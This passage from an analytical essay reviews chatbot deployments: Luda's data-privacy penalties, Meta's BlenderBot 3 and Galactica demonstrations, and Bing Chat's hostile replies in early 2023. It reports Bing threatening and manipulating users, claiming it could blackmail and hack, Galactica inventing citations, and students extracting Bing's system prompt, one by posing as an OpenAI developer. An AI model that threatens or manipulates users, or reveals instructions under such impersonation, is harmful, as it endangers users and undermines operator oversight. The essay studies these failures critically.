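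Lee Jae-woong, an entrepreneur and former head of Socar, blamed the choice of persona. He wrote that a woman of 20 easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in South Korean society, and that developers mindful of this would have chosen a different age and gender. Jeon wanted schools to teach young people about the misuse of technology. Both were concerned with the attitudes that such abuse expresses, since no actual woman received the messages. Luda also posed a more direct danger, because most of its users were teenagers, and a bot that plays along with an adult's sexual messages will probably do the same with a child's.

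The complaint about personal data did not depend on how Luda treated people. Users had submitted their conversations to an app that promised to tell them about their relationships, and Scatter Lab had used those conversations to build a different product. The company replied that the privacy policy its users had agreed to allowed this, but it regretted not explaining it clearly enough. That defence does not cover the other person in each conversation, who may never have installed the app or agreed to its policy.

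### The Commission's decision

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, issued corrective orders, and imposed a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in fines, a total of 103.3 million won (about $92,900). This was the first time the South Korean government had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

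The central question was whether users had consented to Scatter Lab building a chatbot from their KakaoTalk messages. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" as one purpose of data collection, and the company treated logging in as agreement. The Commission ruled that nobody could have foreseen this use from those words, so the company had used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them. *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, adds that the clause did not amount to the users' explicit consent.

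Other violations concerned how the company ran its apps. It processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent. It kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and it neither deleted nor separately stored the data of users inactive for more than a year. It also collected the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. Yonhap gives the numbers as 48,000 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda itself. None of the services set an age limit.

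The Commission also found that Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the conversations it used for training. This seems to contradict the company's claim that it had removed them, but the two statements may refer to different data. Scatter Lab's later assurances were about the database of separate sentences that Luda used as replies, while the Commission was describing the much larger body of text used to train the model. The company may therefore have removed personal details only from the reply database.

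Scatter Lab had made part of the data public before Luda existed. From October 2019 to January 2021, it shared AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sentences contained 22 first names, 34 locations, people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Jo says the locations were precise to the district and neighbourhood, whereas FPF writes that those details were left out. The law allows a company to share pseudonymised data, in which codes or gaps replace identifying details, but not if the data still contain information that could identify someone. Suspending Luda did not remove any copies people had downloaded in those 15 months, just as OpenAI could not have recalled downloaded copies of GPT-2.

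All eight violations concerned personal data. The Commission did not penalise Scatter Lab for Luda's hateful replies or sexual conversations, which the act it enforces does not cover. If people had knowingly licensed their messages for the purpose, the bot could have made the same remarks about lesbians and disabled people without breaking that law. The government had published ethical standards for AI the month Luda launched, but the Commission imposed the penalties under the older data law.

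The penalty comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people. The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case and that the debate had been more intense than ever. He hoped the decision would guide other companies. It probably mattered more as a precedent than as a punishment, because every company with a store of old messages could now see that a vague clause would not let it train a chatbot on them.

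### The lawsuit and the promise to destroy the data

People whose messages Scatter Lab had used also sued. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 of them had signed up for the class action, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. Around 400 people filed the suit, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

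The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, more than four years later. Scatter Lab had argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the model was scientific research, which would have exempted it from asking for consent. The court rejected both arguments, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won a person. If all of the roughly 400 original plaintiffs received awards in that range, the total would be between 40 and 160 million won, about as much as the Commission had imposed on behalf of 600,000 people. Scatter Lab appealed (Wooyoung Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

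On 15 January 2021, three months before the Commission's decision, Scatter Lab said it would destroy Luda's reply database and dialogue model as soon as the official investigations ended. It would then build a new database and model from scratch, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot*.

If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, it can delete the data and still benefit from them, because the model retains what it learned. Destroying the model as well removes that benefit. In Luda's case, the database and the model carried different risks. The reply database held people's actual sentences, so deleting it stopped the bot from repeating them. The dialogue model matched those sentences to conversations and could not reply without the database. Scatter Lab argued that the model could not leak personal information because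 it had learned only patterns of dialogue, and said it was destroying everything only because users were anxious. Even if the company was right about leaks, this did not address the complaint that it had used the messages without permission.

The promise had a large exception, because Scatter Lab would delete the original conversations in Science of Love and Text At only for users who asked, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It would keep the rest but said it would not use them in future dialogue models. The company planned to announce the follow-up measures through notices in the apps, which people who had deleted the apps would not have seen. The Commission later found that the company had kept the data of people who had left.

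Destroying the database also conflicted with the lawsuit. The day before they sued, the plaintiffs asked the court to make Scatter Lab preserve it as evidence. Without it, a person would have struggled to prove that their messages were among the 100 million. Immediate deletion would have protected people's privacy but weakened their claim for damages, so a company has good reason to wait until the investigations and any lawsuits are over. In the meantime, it can stop using the database and restrict access to it.

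### Luda 2.0

Scatter Lab brought Luda back on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension, and moved it from Facebook Messenger to its own platform. The new version used a generative model, Luda Gen1, which composed its replies during the conversation. Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that Scatter Lab said this fundamentally prevented the bot from uttering sentences written by humans. The company had also pseudonymised the personal information in the training data.

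Before the launch, the company tested the new version on users from 4 to 23 October in what it called a split test, apparently a form of A/B test. It compared the new version with a "previous model", presumably an intermediate version it had already been trying out, since the original Luda had been closed for almost two years. Users of the new model talked to it about 40% more each week, and the share who had more than 300 conversations (probably exchanges of messages) on the first day was 67% higher. They also sent 63% more photographs and took 85% more screenshots.

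These numbers measure use rather than safety. The rise in screenshots is not even clear evidence that users approved of Luda, because in 2021 users had saved its hateful replies as well as its charming ones.

Scatter Lab published one measurement of safety. It judged 99.56% of a random sample of replies safe, against a target of 99%, which leaves about one unsafe reply in 227. At that rate, a user who exchanged 300 messages with Luda on the first day would on average have received one or two unsafe replies, and three if the company had only just met its target. If 750,000 people had each received ten replies, about 33,000 of the replies would have been unsafe. How serious such replies were depends on what the company counted as unsafe, which could range from mild rudeness to the kind of remark that led to the first version's shutdown. There is no comparable figure for the first version, so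 the measurement does not show how much Luda had improved.

In August 2022 the company also introduced a system of penalties for abusive users and a model to detect abusive messages. These followed an ethics checklist for chatbots that it had announced with the Ministry of Science and ICT and two public technology bodies. It planned to watch for problem keywords and tighten the penalties after the launch. After the Commission's decision, it had also told Yonhap that it would restrict its services for children under 14.

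In January 2021, rolling Luda back to an earlier version would have achieved almost none of this. The Commission found that Scatter Lab had been using the KakaoTalk conversations since February 2020, so any earlier version the company had kept probably drew on the same messages and blocked fewer expressions. To repair Luda, Scatter Lab had to replace the reply store and the model, and ask users for clearer consent.

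The switch to a generative model did more to protect privacy than to prevent prejudiced replies. Luda no longer sent out stored messages, but generative models can memorise and repeat passages from their training text, so the company's claim to have fundamentally prevented such disclosures was too strong. A model trained on prejudiced conversations can also compose new prejudiced sentences, and the company no longer had a finite list of replies to check. To address prejudice, Scatter Lab relied on further training, which it described as teaching the model the principles of conversations that build close relationships. Luda 2.0 could also respond to photographs, a feature still in beta. Six years earlier, users had found ways to abuse Tay through pictures.

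Scatter Lab recovered commercially. By November 2023 it had two million users, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. It later launched Zeta, a service for chatting with invented characters, open to anyone aged 14 or over. A reporter who tried Zeta for Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found rampant profanity and vulgar language.

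## BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, 2022: Meta kept one demonstration running and closed the other

In 2022 Meta opened two language models to the public as research demonstrations. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for general conversation, went online on 5 August. Within days it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 US election, but Meta kept it running. Galactica, a model for scientists, followed on 15 November. It wrote convincing falsehoods about science, and Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, while BlenderBot 3 was still collecting conversations.

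Meta knew before both releases that the models would sometimes produce false or offensive text, and it warned users. The dispute over its demonstrations was about whether a company may release a model with known faults in order to study them, whereas critics of Tay had asked whether Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble.

### An adults-only research website

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that could search the web and keep notes on what a user had told it. For each message, the model first decided whether to search. If so, it wrote a query, picked a passage from the pages returned, and based its reply on that passage.

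Meta opened the BlenderBot 3 demonstration only to adults in the United States. According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise not to provoke such statements deliberately. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, let Meta publish the conversation without identifying details unless the user unticked it.

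A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. The classifier took the preceding conversation into account, which neither Tay's safeguard nor Luda's list of forbidden expressions apparently did. If a bad reply got through, the user could click thumbs-down and choose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. Meta saved this feedback to train later versions in large batches, so abusive users could not retrain the live model.

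Before the launch, Meta tested the website on a small number of people recruited through advertisements. They flagged 0.16% of the large model's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the people in the trial were much less hostile than the public and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. News coverage and social media had probably drawn people to the public site who wanted to see how badly the bot would behave. Meta had started with a small group, as staged deployment recommends, but the trial was a poor guide to the public launch because the audience was different.

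### The offensive replies and Meta's decision to continue

Over the first weekend, Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, posted screenshots of his conversations with the bot. According to Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, the bot had told him that Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". The bot contradicted itself as freely as Tay had. Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, noted that its descriptions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

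Meta has not explained these replies. Web search may have contributed to the election denial. Shuster and colleagues compared BlenderBot 3 with an OpenAI model on questions about current events. They found that BlenderBot 3 was more specific and up to date, but that it tended to copy from search results and so could repeat outdated or incorrect pages. An article from 2020 would correctly have called Trump the president. The bot's training text, much of it presumably from the same period, could have caused the same error without any search.

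On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demonstration in a note added to the announcement. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that companies need public demonstrations to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Of 260,000 messages from the bot, users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

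### What the flags measured

These percentages amount to about 286 inappropriate messages, 3,500 nonsensical ones and 2,600 off-topic ones. Only 25% of participants had given any feedback, so the figures leave out what the other three quarters thought. An unflagged message may have been harmless, but the user may also have ignored the buttons, left the site in disgust or enjoyed the reply.

The categories also matched the public complaints poorly. "Nonsensical" and "incorrect" shared one menu option, so a user's objection to the claim about Trump would probably have counted toward the same 1.36% as gibberish. An antisemitic remark and a mild insult each counted as one inappropriate message.

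Xu and colleagues later paid crowdworkers to judge about 6,000 of the bot's messages, which makes it possible to check the users' flags. Three workers rated each message, and the majority decided. They found 1.1% inappropriate, whereas users had flagged about 0.1%. If the workers' rate also held during the first weekend, the 260,000 messages included nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones, ten times as many as users reported. The workers also rated as good 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. By their ratings, at most 54.2% of those flags were correct, so users correctly flagged no more than about one in 20 inappropriate messages.

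An operator can use such flags to compare two versions or two groups of users only if people miss about the same share of inappropriate messages in each, and here they did not. The workers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in hostile conversations and 0.59% in the rest, but users flagged almost the same share in both, at 0.104% and 0.099%. Users who are trying to make a bot say something vile have little reason to report it when it does.

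Flags worked better for finding examples of bad messages. The workers rated 82.5% of messages without feedback as good, so a flagged message was far more likely to be bad than one chosen at random. A company can use flags to decide what its staff should read first, but it needs a random sample to estimate how often the bot misbehaves.

A companion study, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), looked at why people do not press the feedback buttons. The researchers recruited 40 people rather than studying the demonstration's visitors, and paid each $100 for a 90-minute session. Participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered a questionnaire and an interview. One explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and said any evaluation would have to wait until afterwards. The researchers concluded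 that the more absorbing a conversation is, the less likely the user is to stop and rate it.

This conclusion rests mainly on the interviews, because the study's small experiment gives it little support. Half the participants saw a simple cartoon face beside the chat. They rated the bot more engaging than the other half did, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.2, but also said they were slightly more willing to give feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. If the conclusion is right, flags will be scarcest in long, absorbing conversations, the kind in which Bing Chat went wrong six months later.

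The 286 reported messages, about one every quarter of an hour from Friday to Monday, were enough to shape public opinion of BlenderBot 3. A reporter needs only one screenshot of an antisemitic reply to show that the bot can produce it, however many pleasant conversations it has had. Pineau gave percentages for how often the bot misbehaved, but much of the public objected to its misbehaving at all.

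### Training BlenderBot 3x on the conversations

Meta kept its promise to publish the data. Xu and colleagues released over 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, containing 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analysed nearly 228,000 of the conversations, dating from the launch to 17 November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automated safety check flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admitted was fairly arbitrary. About a quarter qualified.

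Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, over nine times the rate for the bot's messages. But the bot was not always provoked. Going by the workers' rates, more than a third of its inappropriate messages came in ordinary conversations, because these were so much more common than conversations in which users provoked it.

To train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers first built a reward model, a program that predicts whether a person would call a message good or bad. It agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 free thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and 88.8% of the time when trained on 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers. The paid judgements thus gave better accuracy with about a quarter as much data, although the test somewhat favoured them because other crowdworkers had supplied its correct answers.

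To filter out unreliable feedback, the researchers compared each user's clicks with the reward model's predictions and discarded all feedback from users who disagreed with it too often. This raised the accuracy of the model trained on clicks only to 82%. Filtering by user had helped much more in an earlier experiment that Shuster and colleagues summarise, in which half the simulated users were trolls. Training on the unfiltered feedback produced an error rate of 31%, and removing suspicious users and individual messages cut it to 12%. However, the method can mistake an honest user with unusual opinions for a troll.

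The reward model then labelled the bot's old messages as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated. The chatbot learned to imitate the good ones, except where the user had sent unsafe messages in the same conversation. For the bad ones, the researchers used a technique called Cringe loss, which compares each word of a bad reply with another word the model was likely to produce, and makes the bad word less probable. The improved chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers repeated the training, for three rounds in all.

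Xu and colleagues had the old and new versions reply to 213 conversations held out from the reward model's training, and crowdworkers rated the replies. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share of inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The researchers considered all 213 conversations safe, so the comparison did not measure how either version responded to hostile users.

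They also ran both versions on the public website, for 957 conversations in total. Users liked 3.47% of the new version's messages, up from 2.12%, and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. If the conversations were of average length and split evenly between the versions, the new version received about four of these flags and the old version about nine, too few to show that the new version was safer. Flags for nonsense and repetition rose slightly.

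Meta had claimed in its announcement that the bot became "better and safer" as more people used it. In experiments with a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, training on good and bad replies improved the conversation but did not make the model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%.

To solve this problem, the researchers trained the model to change the subject when a conversation turned nasty. When they trained it with a single stock phrase, the model was safe but used the phrase far too often. It did better when the phrase mentioned the current topic and the training also discouraged changing the subject in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies then rose to 99.6% with almost no loss of quality, although the researchers measured both with their own automatic classifiers.

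### Galactica's two days online

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented their model as a way to cope with the large volume of scientific papers. They trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with chemical formulas and protein sequences. They wrote that it could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and imagined such models writing literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. The main results they reported were for much shorter tasks. The model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, against 49% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored only 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems, though this was more than double the score of a larger Google model.

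Meta's publicity was less careful. The company said that Galactica "can summarize academic papers, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more, as quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). Fine print under every result warned that language models are "prone to hallucinate text", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Hallucinating here means producing plausible statements with no basis in fact.

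Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that every answer Galactica gave him was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative", according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers. It also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter. As with Tay, the safeguard seems to have reacted to the subject of a request without checking what the model wrote, so it blocked a major field of medicine but let invented references through.

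Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* dates Galactica's launch to 15 November, and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) dates the withdrawal to 17 November. The demonstration was therefore online for two days, or the three that most reports give if one counts both the first and the last. Meta said it had "paused" the demonstration. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

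A year later Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had closed the demonstration so that it would not mislead people. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations, and said the public had mistaken a low-key release of a research project for a product. The publicity had encouraged that mistake. Willison (2023) quoted a blunter statement from the paper's lead author, Ross Taylor, who said his overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". (A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training to answer well.) He said the team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask and had trusted four disclaimers to prevent misunderstanding, but journalists asked the model about subjects outside its field.

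After closing the website, Meta left the model's weights available for researchers, and anyone with powerful enough computers could run them. Staff at the model-sharing site Hugging Face disabled a feature that let visitors try Galactica in their browsers on 18 November, according to the edit history of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022), but left the files in place under a licence that forbids commercial use. The withdrawal therefore mainly affected casual users. Someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still run the model, without the warning that had appeared under each result.

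When Meta released its next major model, Llama, in February 2023, it asked researchers to apply for access, a restriction LeCun blamed on the reaction to Galactica. About a week after the release, someone posted a link to Llama's weights on 4chan.

### Learning in public and the cost to bystanders

The best evidence for public demonstrations comes from BlenderBot 3's safety classifier. Researchers score such classifiers out of 100, giving marks for catching unsafe messages and deducting them for false alarms. The original classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four standard test sets, but only 51 on conversations from the demonstration. After Xu and colleagues retrained it on some of those conversations, it scored 98 on them. This comparison makes the original classifier look weaker than it was, because the bot's unsafe replies in the data were ones that classifier had already let through.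 Even so, the standard test sets had led Meta to greatly overestimate the classifier, and the trial with recruited users had not corrected the error. The retrained classifier also did worse on one of the standard sets, where its score fell from 86 to 79.

The counterargument is that the experiment can harm people the chatbot talks about, who never consented to it. BlenderBot 3's users had accepted that they might read offensive statements, but Jewish people who had never visited the website had not. The AI Incident Database's *Meta's BlenderBot 3 Chatbot Demo Made Offensive Antisemitic Comments* lists Jewish people, as well as the users, among those the bot allegedly harmed.

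The weight of this argument depends on how widely the text spreads. BlenderBot 3 answered one person at a time, and its worst replies reached a wider public mostly through journalists who were exposing them. That did less harm than Tay, which posted abuse where its targets could read it. Galactica was more dangerous to people who weren't using it, because it wrote articles, which people copy and pass on. The warning under each result might not be copied with the text, and a later reader might have no reason to doubt a reference that named a real scientist. User flags would have helped even less than they did with BlenderBot 3, because anyone can recognise an insult, but users have to look up a reference to find out that it is invented.

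The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports LeCun's defence that Galactica was a demonstration, meant to assist scientists much as a driving assistant helps a driver. The comparison works for an expert who checks every sentence, but Meta had opened the website to everybody, including people who could not recognise the assistant's errors. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with the same tendency to invent facts and kept it online, but had not presented it as a new way to consult the scientific literature.

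Meyer thought Meta's case for continuing with BlenderBot 3 was fair, since it is better to find such faults in a demonstration than in a finished product. The published data and the improved classifier support his view, but they do not show that Meta had to keep the site open continuously. By the first Monday Meta had 260,000 messages, over ten times as many as its crowdworkers would eventually judge. It could have closed the site for a few weeks, paid people to rate a random sample, retrained the classifier and reopened. Fewer people would have received offensive replies in the meantime, and Meta could have used a second round of conversations to check whether the retraining had worked.

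## Bing Chat, 2022 and 2023: warnings from an early trial and failures in long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine, to people on a waiting list. Within ten days the bot had insulted users, threatened a student and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft kept it running, as Meta had done with BlenderBot 3, but on 17 February it limited each conversation to five turns.

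Like Scatter Lab, Microsoft had already tried its bot on real users. It had been testing a forerunner, Sydney, in India for more than two years, and a user there had complained of the same kind of hostility eleven weeks before the preview.

### The complaint from India

Sydney was the code name of a chat feature that Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one behind Bing Chat. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot was misbehaving. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that it had become rude after the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023) quotes another reply, which included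 the sentence "I do not need or want your feedback."

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were real. They probably were, because a hoaxer would have had to guess in November how Bing Chat would sound in February.

The complaint had no visible effect. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that a customer service representative asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had spent a year in several markets without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic drew attention to the forum post three days after Microsoft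 had limited the conversations.

Like the flags on BlenderBot 3, the complaint was a useful example of a fault but didn't show how often it occurred. The engineers running the trial needed to see it, but the representative who did had apparently not heard of the trial. Microsoft could have briefed its support staff, or put a button in the chat window that sent the whole conversation to the engineers. Even a weekly search of its forum for "Sydney" and likely misspellings would have found the post.

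### What review the trial had

By late 2022, some of the replies to Bing users in India came from an early version of GPT-4, a much more powerful model that Microsoft was testing there. OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The test became public in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in The New York Times.

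Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft has written that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had started the Indian test without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

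If Kokotajlo is right, somebody had noticed the strange behaviour and reported it, although Parakhin believed nobody had complained. Both accounts could be true if the reports reached the board but not Parakhin's team.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's copy of the article still includes that denial. After the Times published the article, Shaw corrected this. Microsoft had looked further, he said, and Bing had in fact run "a small flight" in which an early GPT-4 supplied some of the results. A flight is Microsoft's term for a trial on part of its traffic, much like a canary release. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but said that the board had approved it later. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms.

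OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body, reportedly did not know about the test either. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test.

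The test came up again in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model had not presented a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her assessment seems fair. An advance review might well have missed the hostility, but the board would have learned that a trial was under way and could have asked for the results before Microsoft went further.

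Outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the replies in the November complaint, because Microsoft mixed the early GPT-4 with other results. If an older model wrote them, the hostility was not unique to GPT-4. Microsoft could presumably identify the model from its logs, but it has not published them.

### From the launch to the limit

Microsoft tested extensively before the preview. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its experts worked with OpenAI from late summer 2022 to provoke harmful replies from a version of GPT-4 without safeguards, and later ran adversarial tests on Bing Chat itself. Other testers looked for weaknesses using non-adversarial methods.

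By April 2023 the company also had a system for simulating conversations. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harm, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines adapted from those for human linguists. The system measured harmful content, attempts to get round the safeguards, and statements that the search results did not support. Replies in which a bot sulks or declares its love do not fit easily into any of these categories. If the tests before the launch used similar categories, a tester could have seen such a reply and had no category to record it under.

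OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

On 8 February, the day after the launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the bot to reveal its system prompt. The prompt gave the bot's name as Sydney and included an instruction not to disclose that name. On 9 February, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer and posted it on Twitter.

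On 12 February a user asked where the film Avatar: The Way of Water was showing. Willison (2023) recounts in *Bing* that the bot replied that the film had not come out yet. It insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and eventually wrote, "You have not been a good user." It then let the user choose between apologising, dropping the argument and starting again "with a better attitude".

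Two days later von Hagen asked the bot for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found that he had tweeted about its system prompt, and called him a potential threat. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, and it said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The bot could search the web and write replies, but nobody has shown that it could report anyone to the authorities.

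On 15 February the bot told Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with the developer and then committed murder. On 16 February The New York Times published Roose's two-hour conversation with it. The bot had called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, declared its love for Roose and claimed that he was not happily married. That week it also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him, and accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s. Microsoft limited the conversations on 17 February.

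### Why 71% approval hid the fault

The day before Roose's article, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. The company reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the bot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft thought most users would never run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

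Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use the chat for "general discovery of the world, and for social entertainment". People chatting for fun have no obvious point at which to stop. Someone looking for a restaurant usually stops once the bot has found one, so testers who treated Bing Chat as a search tool would have held mostly short conversations.

A hypothetical example shows how approval could be high despite the serious fault. Suppose users rate 100,000 answers, 1,000 of them from long sessions, and 500 of those are hostile. Even if users give every hostile answer a thumbs-down, approval falls only from 71% to about 70.6%, a drop that a day of slow servers could also cause.

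The real 71% figure may have been even less sensitive to hostile replies. It may include ratings of the AI-written summaries that Bing also showed beside ordinary search results. A thumbs-down for an out-of-date sports score counted the same as one for a threat. Some users enjoyed the strange replies and may have approved of them, while others, like the participants in Meta's study of feedback buttons, were probably too absorbed in the conversation to rate anything. To detect hostility, an operator has to count hostile replies, with a separate count for long sessions.

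### Possible causes of the hostility

Microsoft's post proposed two causes: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes responded in the tone of the user's messages.

Session length mattered because Bing, like other chatbots, sent the model the recent conversation with each new message, so the model had to continue a text that included its own earlier replies. A language model is trained to continue text plausibly, and after three quarrelsome replies the most plausible fourth is another quarrelsome one. Slight irritability at the sixth turn can therefore become open hostility by the fifteenth. Microsoft confirmed that the model received the recent conversation and that long sessions caused trouble, but this explanation of how the hostility built up is an inference.

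Imitation of the user's tone can explain the bot's replies to people who were trying to provoke it, but not the argument about Avatar. That user was persistent but civil, and even asked how to regain the bot's trust, so the only rudeness the model could have imitated was its own.

Web search results could also shape the bot's behaviour. Von Hagen's question was apparently the first message of a new session, yet the bot could call him a threat because it had found his tweets. Once newspapers had reported on Sydney, searches could also return articles about a hostile, lovesick chatbot, and the model could continue in the same character. When the Associated Press asked the bot about its behaviour, it replied that it was "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot", in a passage Willison quoted. Search thus gave the bot a kind of memory between sessions, although each session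 began without the earlier conversations. But press coverage cannot have been the original cause of the behaviour, because there was none for the bot to find when the Indian user complained in November 2022.

Willison suspected that Bing's behaviour came from how its model was trained. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything like Bing's replies. Willison inferred from the leaked system prompt that Microsoft might have skipped this training and connected a new OpenAI model to the search engine with written instructions for how to behave.

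In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running an early version of GPT-4, as GeekWire reported. OpenAI spent the months before GPT-4's release adjusting it with human feedback, so the early version may well have had less of this training. The bot's repetitiveness is consistent with this, since models without such training tend to repeat themselves. Neither company has published enough about the early version to confirm whether it had less training.

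Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the leaked prompt was genuine. Willison wondered whether its request for "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" replies had something to do with the bot's strangeness. The threat to von Hagen is better evidence of the prompt's influence. The prompt described its rules as "confidential and permanent", and the bot used the same words in its threat. It also repeated the prompt's ban on creative writing for "influential politicians, activists or state heads", although von Hagen's question had nothing to do with that. But the prompt cannot explain the whole threat, because it contained nothing like the bot's promise not to harm him "unless you harm me first".

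These causes probably worked together. A model with too little training in how to respond to being contradicted would have been prone to argue, and long sessions, search results and the prompt each gave it more to argue about.

### Five turns a session

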